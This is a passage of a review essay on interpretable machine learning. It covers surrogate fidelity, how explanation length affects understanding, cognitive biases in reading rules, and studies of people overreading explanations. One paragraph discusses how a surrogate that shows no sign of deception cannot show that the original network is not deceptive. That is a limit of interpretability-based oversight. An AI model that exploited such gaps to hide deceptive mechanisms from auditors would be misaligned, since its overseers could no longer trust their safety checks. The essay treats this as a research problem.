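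Another comparison used pairs of versions of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. The circuit for each version worked on the other in only 43 of 136 pairs. In one model, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. Rai and colleagues propose grouping similar examples before looking for circuits.

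These failures matter if people use a stand-in to check that a network is safe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a stand-in may contain mechanisms the original lacks, or miss ones it has, so finding no sign of deception in the stand-in doesn't show that the original is free of it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that matching outputs can't show whether the two share mechanisms, because different mechanisms may produce the same outputs in every test. Stronger evidence comes from changing a feature found in the stand-in within the original network and seeing how the network's output changes.

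Even that evidence may not carry over to new input. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 Transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. In training, every valid string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, while every invalid string failed both tests. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on such strings. They differed on strings like ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but aren't properly nested. Some networks judged these strings by counting, some by nesting, and a few by the first bracket alone. The explanation "it counts the brackets" would have had near-perfect fidelity for all 270 networks on familiar strings, but been badly wrong about many of them on strings like ")(".

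When the researchers disabled the networks' attention patterns, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on unfamiliar strings often changed substantially. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Even so, the attention patterns on familiar strings helped predict which rule a network would follow on unfamiliar ones.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found the internal features that language models used to solve five tasks, then checked whether the models still used them after a change such as pricing items in lira instead of dollars. This causal evidence predicted which answers would be correct better than earlier methods did, by 13.84% on average on a standard measure. So an explanation fitted to familiar cases can be informative about new ones, but how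 well it matches the model on the familiar cases doesn't show whether it will be.

### When the short model makes the decision

Rudin's answer to these problems is to drop the surrogate and let a short model make the decisions, which gives it perfect fidelity. If the bank simply approved everyone who earned more than £30,000, the rule would match every decision, whatever the mix of salaried and self-employed applicants. There would also be no hidden mechanism that might behave differently on unfamiliar cases.

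Averaging can also hide differences in accuracy. If 10% of borrowers are self-employed, a rule that correctly predicts repayment for 95% of salaried borrowers and 40% of the self-employed is right 89.5% of the time overall, and a reader can't tell from that figure which group has more errors. The penalty on length can make this worse. Suppose the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. If only 10 borrowers in 1,000 are self-employed and the model is wrong about six of them, even a perfect rule for the self-employed would reduce the error rate by 0.6 points, so the algorithm would leave it out.

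The other omissions also limit what the model shows about the world. A formula with one weight for loan size accurately describes its own calculations, but it misses any interaction between loan size and savings in real defaults. A model that uses income and omits home ownership provides no evidence that home ownership is unrelated to repayment. A rejected applicant receives the true reason for the decision, but that reason might have been different if the bank had chosen another, equally accurate model. Rudin accepts that an interpretable model needn't identify causes, and gives the example of past crimes, which help to predict future ones without causing them.

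A readable model gives people a chance to notice what it leaves out. The COMPAS risk tool ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a short, open model, they could see it. Similarly, when Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%, but readable models exposed problems in the data, and fixing those led to significant improvements.

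However, people need prior knowledge to notice an omission. Fürnkranz and colleagues call a model more justifiable if it violates fewer of the constraints set by its user's knowledge. A judge knows that the seriousness of a crime matters and can notice that it is missing. But a loan officer who has never suspected that large loans are riskier for people without savings would see a term for loan size in the formula and have no reason to look for anything more.

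## Experiments on the length of explanations

A longer model leaves out less, which might make it less likely to mislead people, but it also gives them more to read, and the extra material may change how they use the model. Researchers have measured how a model's length affects people's understanding of it, how much they believe it, and what they do with its predictions. These effects don't always change together.

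### Reading longer rule sets

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested understanding with invented aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Participants saw rules about what an alien likes to eat in certain situations, a description of its current situation and a suggested meal. They had to say whether the meal fit the rules. Other participants did the same task with symptoms and medicines. The rule sets had 2, 6 or 10 lines.

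Each extra line added 3.8 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly about food and 3.3 seconds to the time for medicine, so they needed about half a minute longer for ten lines than for two. They also rated the ten-line sets about 1.4 points lower on a ten-point scale. Accuracy fell slightly as the rule sets got longer, but the fall was clearly reliable only for medicines.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, followed this up with explanations of 2, 5 and 10 lines and two more tasks. In one, people predicted what the system would recommend, which measures simulatability. In the other, they judged whether a change in the alien's situation would alter its satisfaction with a recommendation. Each extra line now added only about one second to response time, and length had no reliable effect on accuracy.

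The type of question mattered much more than the length of the explanation. The odds of a correct answer were at most a quarter as high when people had to judge the effect of a change as when they had to predict a recommendation. People also rated the questions about a change roughly one point harder on a five-point scale, while eight extra lines of explanation raised the difficulty rating by only 0.4 points.

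Both teams told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded those who failed the practice questions, so any difficulty probably showed up as extra time instead of extra mistakes. In the second study, fewer than half of the 900 recruits remained.

These results have little bearing on overgeneralisation. Every question could be answered from the rules, so participants never had to recognise that a question was outside the rules' scope. Lage and colleagues also used a different alien for each question, partly to discourage participants from generalising.

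The same experiments also compared rule sets that have more lines with rule sets that have longer ones. A rule set can define a term, for example by stating that coughing or checking the news counts as "windy", and then use that term in later rules. It can also repeat "coughing or checking the news" wherever the term would appear, which makes the lines fewer but longer. People answered faster without the definitions, by 12 to 15 seconds in the first study and 8 to 13 seconds in the second, although both teams had expected the definitions to save time.

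### Two features or eight

The house-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues covered all three outcomes. The four experiments involved 3,800 people, who needed no expertise. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York flats. Some got predictions from the two-feature formula and others from an eight-feature one. Half of each group also saw the formula's weights, while for the other half the model was a black box. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat.

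People who saw the weights of the two-feature formula guessed its predictions best. Those who saw all the weights of the eight-feature formula did worst, worse even than people who saw no weights. Showing the weights therefore helped people understand the short formula but not the long one.

Better understanding did not lead people to follow the model more closely. On ordinary flats the model was more accurate than its users, so they would have done better on average by copying its predictions. People who saw the two-feature formula strayed as far from the model's predictions as people with the eight-feature black box did. The formula group reported slightly more confidence in the predictions, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but the difference was not reliable when the researchers repeated the experiment.

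The last two flats tested whether people would notice a mistake. One was an invented flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the two-feature formula priced at $1,516,000. Both formulas overpriced it because neither accounted for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. People with any model gave higher estimates than people without one, and those who could see the weights stayed closest to the inflated price. The number of features had no strong effect.

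The other unusual flat was the real one with two bathrooms that sold for $649,000. Here too, people did better without a model, and people who saw the weights made larger errors than people who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results.

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, changed the order of events. Participants estimated the price of every flat before they heard about any model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model, which psychologists call the weight of advice:

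weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $700,000, sees a prediction of $800,000 and settles on $750,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. By this measure, the visible two-feature formula influenced people about as much as the eight-feature black box. This time, people who saw the weights were as good as everyone else at correcting the model's mistakes, perhaps because they had already looked closely at each flat.

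In the fourth experiment, 800 people used only the two-feature model. Some saw a red warning when a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who could see the weights again stayed closer to the inflated prices. With the warning, seeing the weights made no reliable difference.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights caused information overload, distracting people from the flat's odd features. The weights may instead have given people a reason to believe the price. Someone who has read that each bathroom adds $350,000 may think that three bathrooms really make a small flat worth $1.5 million. The warning could have corrected either problem, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. Overload also seems a less plausible explanation for a formula with two weights than for one with eight.

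An unplanned result from a pilot study fits the second possibility. Participants estimated each flat's price, then saw the model's prediction for it before moving to the next flat. People who had seen the two-feature formula gave estimates that were closer to the model's predictions, even before seeing each prediction. The researchers suspect that these participants had learned the weights from earlier flats and were applying them themselves. This would help with ordinary flats, where the formula works well, but would lead them to repeat its mistake on a flat with too many bathrooms.

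### The whole truth and nothing but the truth

Two explanations of the same length can differ in how much of a system they cover and how accurately they describe it. Kulesza and colleagues varied these two qualities in their 2013 study of a music service. Lage and colleagues summarise them as completeness (the whole truth) and soundness (nothing but the truth).

An explanation of the Florida rule list that gave only the rule about having more than three prior offences would be accurate but incomplete. A summary such as "young men and people with long records" would cover more of the list, but less accurately, because it would leave out the exact ages and numbers of offences.

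Kulesza and colleagues found that completeness was important for building an accurate mental model, a person's picture of how a system works. This favours longer explanations if the extra length covers more of the system. However, the study was qualitative, so it is better evidence that completeness can help than of how much it helps.

This result can be consistent with the poor performance of people who saw the eight-feature formula. The six additional features barely changed the formula's accuracy, and its predictions for the flats were almost the same as those of the shorter formula. Its readers therefore had more to take in but learned little more about the prices. One weight may also have confused them. The formula subtracted money for each additional room to offset what it had already added for bedrooms and bathrooms, and readers could easily have taken this for an error.

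### Which rules people find plausible

Early studies gave conflicting results on whether people prefer small models. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Huysmans and colleagues in which people using larger models answered less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence. Also in 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students to compare models. The students found larger ones easier to understand for data on labour, a subject they were expected to know about, but preferred smaller ones for data on contact lenses. In 1993, Kononenko found that medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree because they were too short.

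Part of the disagreement may arise because rules have different purposes. Some rules separate one class from others with as few conditions as possible. "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to pick out an elephant, but gives a poor idea of what elephants are like. Other rules describe the class, such as "elephants are heavy, large and grey, with big ears, tusks and a trunk".

Fürnkranz and colleagues give two rule lists that recognise poisonous mushrooms. Each covers all 3,916 poisonous mushrooms in the data and no edible ones. The first list has 11 rules and 13 conditions in total. Its first rule, "the odour is foul", covers 2,160 mushrooms. The second list has 7 rules and 35 conditions. Its first rule covers 2,192 mushrooms and requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring. Which list is shorter therefore depends on whether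 length is measured in rules or conditions.

Fürnkranz and colleagues collected about 3,000 judgements from 390 online workers to find out which kind of rule people believe. In the first experiment, participants said which rule in each of 158 pairs seemed more plausible. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule that covered a similar number of cases and were mostly about equally precise. In one pair, both rules predicted that a mushroom was edible. The shorter rule applied if it smelled of anise, and the longer rule applied if it had broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, one ring and brown spores.

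People tended to find longer rules more plausible for mushrooms and for the quality of life in cities, with correlations between length and plausibility of 0.37 and 0.20. Length made no reliable difference for the other two subjects, traffic accidents and film ratings. The preference for fewer causes found in psychology experiments therefore didn't appear with these rules, though participants here were comparing conditions for a prediction rather than rival causes of a single event.

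Some of the preference for longer rules may come from misreading "and". If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, the guests don't all have to be both. A reader who interprets a rule in the same way will overgeneralise longer rules, because they will think that each added condition makes the rule apply to more cases, when it makes it apply to fewer.

In a second experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues admitted only people who had passed a test on the meaning of "and". The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) but remained for mushrooms (0.28). However, 31% to 44% of people failed the entry quiz, compared with 11% to 13% in the first experiment, so those who passed may have differed from the first group in other ways, such as being more careful.

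Rules also tended to seem more plausible if they contained at least one condition that other workers had rated as highly relevant, except for rules about traffic accidents. A longer rule has more chances to include such a condition, so people may sometimes prefer it for that condition rather than for its length.

### Misreadings that favour long or short rules

*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) lists twenty biases that could affect how people read rules, including the misreading of "and". In an earlier experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, about a quarter of participants took "and" to include people who belonged to either of two groups. The table gives five more biases that could make people favour rules of a particular length.

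| Bias | How it could affect a reader | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Information bias | Values an extra condition even if it is irrelevant | Longer rules |
| Averaging | Averages the probabilities of the conditions instead of multiplying them | Longer rules |
| Insensitivity to sample size | Trusts a high success rate based on few cases | Longer rules |
| Weak evidence effect | Finds a rule less convincing after reading a weak reason in its favour | Shorter rules |
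| Ambiguity aversion | Avoids rules that contain unfamiliar conditions | Usually shorter rules |

A longer rule can seem to apply as often as a shorter one to a reader who averages the probabilities of the conditions. If two independent conditions each hold in 80% of cases, both hold in 64%. With a third such condition, all three hold in only 51%. The average is 80% for both rules.

Sample size matters because a longer rule can fit a small group of cases very closely. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this with films. One of their rules predicted that English-language films would have bad ratings, and was correct for 518 of 995 films (52%). A longer rule added the condition that the film came out in 2010, and was correct for 29 of 55 (53%). With only 55 films, chance could easily move the second figure by seven percentage points, so the difference is not evidence that the longer rule is more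 accurate.

When participants saw figures like these, they tended to prefer the rule with the higher percentage (a correlation of 0.24). The number of films behind the percentage had no reliable effect. A designer trying to show how well a rule works may therefore make a long rule seem better than it is. Kliegr and colleagues recommend giving the number of cases with each percentage, and a range that shows how uncertain the percentage is.

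People also often confuse the probability of B given A with the probability of A given B, a bias that is more dangerous with short rules. In one experiment, about half of the participants gave estimates that mostly matched the wrong probability. A reader who made this mistake with the rule "if the odour is foul, the mushroom is poisonous" would conclude that poisonous mushrooms smell foul, and would think 1,756 of the 3,916 poisonous mushrooms were safe. Kliegr and colleagues suggest that rules describing a class in full may be better for people who are likely to make this mistake.

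Most of the review by Kliegr and colleagues consists of predictions. They took the biases from psychology and found no earlier study that tested them on machine learning. They also misreport one of the experiments on length, saying that people simulated the eight-feature formula better than the two-feature one, when the opposite was true.

### When longer explanations raise confidence

Lage and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues on systems that advise doctors, in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented overreliance but reduced trust.

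More explanation can also improve decisions. Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020), in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, asked machine learning experts to judge predictions about acute kidney injury. The experts first saw the patient's data, the model's prediction and one explanation, then received further explanations that showed other aspects of the model. Their performance and confidence both increased. Some of the improvement could have come from looking at the case a second time, because the extra explanations came later.

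Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people were more confident in a language model's answers when the explanations were longer, even when the answers were no more accurate. People also overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Their estimates became more accurate when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's confidence.

These language-model explanations were prose, not rules or formulas, so the effect may differ for interpretable models. Still, it shows why people's confidence is a poor guide to how long an explanation should be. The kidney experts and the language-model users both became more confident with more explanation, but a longer explanation from the language model did not indicate that its answer was right.

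### Do short models mislead more?

None of these experiments found that longer models cause less overgeneralisation, which they should if short models are especially likely to cause it, as the fourth premise holds. The closest test was the flat with three bathrooms, where people accepted the inflated price about as readily from a model with eight features as from one with two.

That result weakens the premise less than it might seem to, because the longer formula also ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms and so gave readers no more information about the exception. A better test would compare the two-feature formula with a longer one that predicts a lower price for flats with too many bathrooms, using both ordinary and unusual flats. If readers of the longer formula still overpriced the unusual flats, that would be strong evidence against the premise.

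For now, the evidence better supports the view that short and long explanations mislead people in different ways. A short formula is easy to remember, so people can apply it to cases where it fails. They may also mistake the single condition in a short rule for the only sign of danger. They may think a long rule covers more cases than it does, or trust it because of a percentage based on very few cases. Long explanations can also make people more confident in an answer that is no more likely to be right.

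Lengthening an explanation is therefore not enough to reduce overgeneralisation. People in Kulesza and colleagues' study benefited when an explanation covered more of the system, but six nearly redundant features made the house-price formula harder to use. The added text would have to identify where the short explanation stops working, as the red warning did for the unusual flats.

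## Reading more into an explanation than it says

In the house-price experiment, the red warning showed people which flats the formula might misprice. But people can also go wrong with an explanation that is accurate for the case in front of them, if they use it to answer a question it doesn't settle. To avoid this, they need to know the explanation's scope, which is rarely described.

### Questions that an explanation leaves open

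A feature-importance chart has a bar for each feature, and a longer bar means that the model relies more on that feature. The chart doesn't show whether a higher value of the feature raises or lowers the prediction. For a formula with weights *w*₁ to *wₙ*, one common method ignores the sign of each weight and divides its size by the total:

importance of feature *j* = |*wⱼ*| / (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*wₙ*|)

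If a formula for diabetes risk has a weight of 3 for blood sugar and −1 for exercise, the bars in the chart are 75% and 25%. A formula with weights of 3 and 1 produces the same chart, even though exercise raises the predicted risk in this formula and lowers it in the first.

A counterfactual does not show how important each feature was. For example, a patient might learn that the model would have predicted a low risk if her blood sugar had been 150 and her body mass index (BMI) 29. Her age might still have contributed more to the prediction than either. If the method suggests only changes that a person could make, it will never mention age.

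A decision surface maps a model's predictions for one person. Two features form the axes, and the colour at each point shows what the model would predict for that combination if the person's other features stayed the same. A reader can see how changing those two features would affect the prediction, but can't compare their effects with those of features that aren't on the map.

Even when people see a complete decision tree, they may overestimate the importance of its first question. The Florida tree starts with prior offences, yet it predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man whatever his record.

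### A test with unanswerable questions

Xuan and colleagues showed these four types of explanation to 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. About half saw explanations of a decision tree, and the others saw explanations of a logistic regression, a linear formula that converts its total into a probability. Both models predicted whether a person had a high risk of a chronic disease. Each explanation concerned a different patient and supposedly a different disease, so that participants couldn't use one to answer questions about another.

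Participants judged two statements about each explanation as true, false or impossible to infer from it. Only one of the two could be judged true or false from the explanation. For example, a decision surface showed whether a patient's result would change if her blood sugar rose to 135 and her BMI to 36, but not whether blood sugar and BMI were the most influential of all seven features. The explanations came directly from interpretable models and had perfect fidelity, so they weren't misleading people by misrepresenting the model.

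On the answerable statements, 85% of participants were right about the decision surface, 68% about feature importance, 53% about the counterfactual and 50% about the model itself. They did much worse on the unanswerable statements. For the counterfactual, 39% recognised that the explanation didn't give them enough information to answer, and the results for the other three were reliably lower. Random choice among the three answers would be right 33% of the time. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" for 1.9 of their eight statements, when it was correct for four.

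Xuan and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to misinterpret explanations they find easy to understand. Their results only partly support this. People understood the counterfactual less well than the decision surface or the importance chart, and they read less into it. But they also had trouble understanding the model itself, and they weren't reliably better at recognising what the counterfactual left open than they were with the two easier explanations. People who got more of the answerable statements right were no better or worse on the unanswerable ones. A safer conclusion is that understanding an explanation doesn't help people see its limits.

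Confidence was a good sign of understanding only for the answerable statements, where people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong for all four explanations. On the unanswerable statements, this reversed for two of the explanations, feature importance and the model itself. People who drew an unsupported conclusion from these were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't draw one. The other two explanations showed no reliable difference. The answer options may partly explain the reversal, since someone who feels unsure would naturally choose "cannot infer". However, the least confident participants chose it only slightly more often than average.

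Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, whether each explanation was detailed enough. They rated the model itself 0.4 points lower than the importance chart and 0.6 points lower than the decision surface. The model shows exactly how it makes predictions, while the chart only briefly summarises this, so perceived completeness was a poor guide to what an explanation covered. The counterfactual was rated lowest and was also the explanation people overread least. People may be more careful with an explanation that seems incomplete, though four explanations are too few to establish this.

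The tree used three features and the formula used all seven. People in both groups did about equally well on the answerable statements, but those who saw explanations of the tree recognised fewer of the unanswerable ones. This fits the premise that short models invite overgeneralisation. But the models also differed in form, and the two groups judged some different statements, so length may not explain the result.

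### From one case to others

People may also take an explanation of one prediction as a description of the whole model. In the earlier loan example, loan size mattered much less for applicants with savings than for those without. A local explanation for someone with savings would correctly show that loan size had little effect. A reader who applied it to every applicant would wrongly conclude that loan size hardly affected the model's predictions.

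Chromik and colleagues found in 2021 that people make this mistake. According to Xuan and colleagues, participants in that study saw how much each feature had contributed to a single prediction and used this to draw conclusions about the model in general. Chromik's team connected the result to the illusion of explanatory depth, because participants overestimated how much they had understood.

The opposite mistake is to apply a general pattern to someone it doesn't fit. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, give an example from a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The model generally gives older passengers a lower chance of survival. But changing one survivor's age from 37 to 70 doesn't reverse the prediction, because this passenger was travelling first class. A reader who applied the general pattern might expect it to.

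People can also apply an explanation of one task to another. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, cite research by Bauer and colleagues in which beliefs people formed from explanations affected other kinds of decision. Wang and colleagues studied pairs of related predictions, such as the risks of diabetes and heart disease. In one of their examples, BMI has a similar weight in both predictions, but age has 1.6 times as much weight for heart disease as for diabetes. Blood sugar has about a fifth as much weight for heart disease as for diabetes, and its effect is in the opposite direction. Someone who used the diabetes weights to judge heart disease risk would therefore be roughly right about BMI but badly wrong about blood sugar.

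In a preliminary study with 16 university students, those given no explanation for the second task tended to reuse the one from the first. One student multiplied the new patient's values by the old weights. Another 14 students worked with pairs of models that predicted the same outcome from partly different features. One of them, given no explanation of the second model, copied the first model's weights across by their position on the screen, even for features that appeared in only one of the models.

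These students had to estimate what the second model would predict, and the first explanation was often the best information they had. Their answers show how readily people reuse an explanation when they have to answer, but not whether they would do so if they could decline.

Wang and colleagues then tested a remedy on 400 people. Some participants saw how each weight changed between the tasks, with labels for weights that grew, shrank or reversed direction. The researchers measured whether people's estimates were closer to the figure implied by the right explanation or by the other task's explanation. Participants who saw the changes were the best at following the right explanation. Participants could earn bonuses for accuracy and spent a median of 71 minutes on the study, so the labels might help casual readers less.

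### Whether expertise protects readers

Technical training doesn't seem to be enough to prevent these mistakes. In the experiment with unanswerable statements, people with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics did better on the answerable statements, but not reliably on the unanswerable ones. People with more education did somewhat better on both.

Kaur and colleagues studied 119 people who work with machine learning and had more than three years' experience on average. They explored a model that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then answered five multiple-choice questions about it. One group had no special tools, two had charts that explained the model, and two had interactive tools for exploring it.

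The group without tools answered 59% of the questions correctly, while the four groups with tools averaged between 41% and 44%. Two of the five possible answers to each question were correct, so random choice would have given 40%. People with the tools often picked an answer that looked right on a chart rather than choosing at random. For one question, participants had to work out the model's prediction from a chart of how much each feature had contributed to it. The contributions added up to a high income, but a tempting wrong answer relied on a single large negative bar.

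People with the tools spent three to five minutes on the questions, while the group without them spent about 20. Kaur and colleagues attribute the errors to satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough. The group without tools could open hints, at least one of which contained an explanatory chart, so the comparison doesn't show that explanations are harmful in themselves. People in this group also read more documentation and wrote more of their own code, and they may have done better because they had to put effort into getting their explanations.

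Of these practitioners, those who had spent more time with interpretability tools were slightly less likely to choose wrong answers that looked right on a chart, but prior experience explained only about 9% of the variation. People who answered more accurately tended to be less confident and more suspicious of errors in the data. These results were exploratory, and the study had no lay participants for comparison.

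Kaur's questions could all be answered from the material, so they tested whether practitioners misread explanations, not whether they recognised the explanations' limits. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Collaris and colleagues that relates more closely to those limits. It found that data scientists' expectations of local feature importance didn't consistently match the assumptions behind the methods that calculate it.

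### When extra explanations don't help

If people overread an explanation because it lacks something they want to know, a second explanation that provides it might solve the problem. For example, after the experiment with unanswerable statements, the researchers suggested showing an importance chart alongside a counterfactual. They thought it impractical to list everything an explanation leaves open.

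Xuan and colleagues tested the idea in their 2026 study by interviewing nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. The interviews concerned an applicant called Alex who wanted a higher credit limit. A neural network had given him a score of 31 out of 100, and he needed 50. Participants saw three local explanations, one at a time:

- A feature-importance chart showed how much each feature had raised or lowered Alex's score.
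- A counterfactual gave the smallest set of changes that would lead to approval.
- A set of what-if curves showed how Alex's score would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same.

Participants answered the same four questions using each explanation alone, but no explanation gave enough information to answer all four. The table shows how many of the nine participants relied on an unsupported assumption to answer a question that the explanation left open.

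| Question | Importance chart | Counterfactual | What-if curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features had the biggest impact? | Answerable | 7 | 9 |
| Did this feature's current value help or hurt? | Answerable | 4 | 6 |
| Would increasing this feature raise the score? | 4 | 1 | Answerable |
| What could Alex change to reach 50? | 3 | Answerable | Answerable |

That makes 34 cases out of a possible 63. The participants were usually right about what each explanation showed, and their mistakes followed a plausible logic. One participant thought three features had lowered Alex's score because their values were too low, so he needed to increase them. But a value can also lower a score by being too high. If Alex has used 90% of his available credit, that may well have lowered his score, and using more is unlikely to help.

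Another participant thought that the on-time payment rate had affected the result most because it had the steepest curve. A steep curve means that changing the rate would change the score a lot, whereas the importance chart measures how far Alex's current rate moved his score from the average applicant's. If his payment rate is average, it may have contributed almost nothing, however steep the curve.

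All nine also assumed that the trends in Alex's curves would hold for other applicants, much as Chromik's participants had generalised from single predictions. They all added up the effects of several curves to work out how Alex could reach 50. Xuan and colleagues count this as a correct use of the curves, but it is reliable only if the features don't interact. Their later test avoided this problem by asking about changes to a single feature.

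The participants then saw all three explanations together, so they had the information to answer every question correctly. Most kept using the explanation they found most intuitive. One had ranked the features from the curves, saw that the importance chart seemed to agree, and took this as proof that curves show importance. Another couldn't make sense of the importance chart and went back to the curves for everything.

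A chatbot didn't reliably help either. It answered each question with a suitable explanation but never mentioned that the original explanation couldn't answer the question. After reading about feature importance, one participant still believed that the features in a counterfactual must be the important ones.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", a term they adapt from software engineering. A what-if curve looks simple because it leaves out how the method produced it. Readers don't need those details to see what would happen if Alex paid more bills on time, but they do need them to judge whether the curve can show which feature mattered most. Without them, the participants made up their own account of how the explanation worked.

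### Stating the limits

Research on correcting misconceptions suggests why the extra explanations failed. People often keep a false belief when they only read the correct information. They are more likely to change their minds if they also learn that the belief is wrong and why. Xuan and colleagues used this research to design a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. When a user asks a question, the chatbot checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer it. If not, it states the relevant limit of that explanation and the reason for it, then shows an explanation that does answer the question.

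The chatbot mentions only the limit that matters for the user's question, so there is no need to list every limit in advance. It depends on a language model (GPT-5.1) to work out what the user wants to know. When the researchers checked 100 questions from their experiment, the language model had chosen an appropriate tool for 83.

Each of the experiment's 316 participants saw either importance charts or what-if curves for two sample applicants. One group had only the explanation and a brief description of it. A second group also used a version of the chatbot that stated limits but didn't add explanations, and a third used the full version. People in both chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each sample applicant. Then, without the chatbot, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. Six were unanswerable, and the table shows how often people recognised them.

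| Help before the test | Importance chart | What-if curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that stated limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that stated limits and added a fitting explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who had only the importance chart recognised unanswerable questions at about the rate expected from guessing, which is about 28%. Stating the limits helped, but people still missed half of the unanswerable questions about the chart and two thirds of those about the curves. Adding a fitting explanation raised recognition by a further 16 percentage points for the chart and 26 for the curves.

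Xuan and colleagues suggest that a stated limit leaves people with an unanswered question, while a fitting explanation answers it and makes the limit clearer by contrast. People often wanted to know more, and 77.5% of their questions to the chatbot went beyond the explanation on the screen. People who saw only the limits of the importance chart also rated the chart as less detailed than people who had used no chatbot did, but those who received fitting explanations too did not.

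No group received fitting explanations without the stated limits, so the experiment can't show how much the limits added. The evidence that extra explanations aren't enough comes from the nine interviews. People took the test straight after the practice, so they may forget the limits later. Even with the full chatbot, they answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions as if the explanation gave the answer.

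### Whether "cannot tell" is a fair answer

A person who answers an unanswerable question may be making a sensible guess. In the experiment with 200 people, one statement was that a higher BMI and age would increase the model's predicted risk of diabetes. The importance chart didn't show this, so answering "true" counted as a mistake. But most people know that older and heavier people are at greater risk, and a model fitted to real patients probably reflects that. Participants were asked to rely on the explanation, but outside an experiment it would usually be foolish to ignore what one already knows.

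People may also avoid "cannot tell" because test questions normally have answers, in which case the test format would cause some of the errors. Neither experiment included a group that answered the same questions without seeing an explanation, so the results can't separate these possibilities from overreading.

In some cases, "cannot tell" may not be the correct answer. For example, participants who saw the whole decision tree judged whether blood pressure had the most impact on one patient's result. They could have changed each feature in turn to see which changes altered the prediction. Whether that answers the question depends on what "impact" means.

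The interviews are the best evidence that people aren't just guessing from what they already know. Participants explained their answers by pointing to the steepness of a curve or the direction of a suggested change, so they believed the explanation supported those answers. Guesses from prior knowledge would also be less reliable on less familiar subjects. Most people know that paying bills on time helps a credit score, but it is much harder to guess whether a model will treat a large number of past loans as a sign of experience or of risk.

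The chatbot's users also got better at the answerable questions. Accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6% to 80.4% for the importance chart with the full chatbot, and by 13.4 percentage points for the what-if curves. It would have fallen if users had only learned to choose "cannot tell" more often, which was possible because their instructions told them to find out what the explanation could and couldn't provide. Neither the instructions nor the time spent can explain why the full chatbot worked better than the version that only stated limits, because both groups received the same instructions and spent about the same time on the study.

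The low scores therefore probably overstate how often people misunderstand an explanation's scope, but the improvement with the chatbot is harder to dismiss. A fairer test would use invented features, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. It would also let them mark an answer as a guess.

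## Ways of dividing a model into separately explained parts

People misuse an explanation less when they are told where it stops applying. A partitioned explanation can include this information from the start, because each part comes with the condition under which it applies or the question it answers.

*GRANITE* (2026) defines a partition as a division into regions such that every possible case belongs to exactly one. A designer can also divide the task into subproblems. For example, a lender might score an applicant's payment history and debts separately, then combine the scores. An explanation of one region uses all the relevant facts but applies only to the cases in that region, while an explanation of one subproblem applies to every case but leaves out some of the facts.

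### Rules that state their own region

The lines of a rule list already divide the cases, but each line applies only to cases that the earlier lines don't cover, so a reader can't tell from its condition alone which cases it applies to. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) proposes decision sets to avoid this problem.

A decision set removes the "otherwise" between the rules, so each rule applies to everyone who meets its condition, and people can read the rules in any order. To build the set, an algorithm collects many candidate rules and searches for a combination with a high score. A set scores higher if its rules are accurate and few, have short conditions and overlap little. Filip and Kliegr point out in *PyIDS* that users set how much each of these criteria counts. Finding the best set would take too long for most problems, so the algorithm returns one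 that is guaranteed to reach at least two fifths of the best possible score.

A decision set makes predictions itself. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, adapted the idea to build surrogates, with a method called MUSE. Its explanations have two levels. An outer condition, such as "the patient smokes and does not exercise", marks off a region, and a few rules inside it describe what the complex model predicts there. Leaving out some constants, MUSE looks for the explanation with the highest value of

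λ₁ × coverage − λ₂ × disagreements − λ₃ × rule overlap − λ₄ × conditions − λ₅ × shared features

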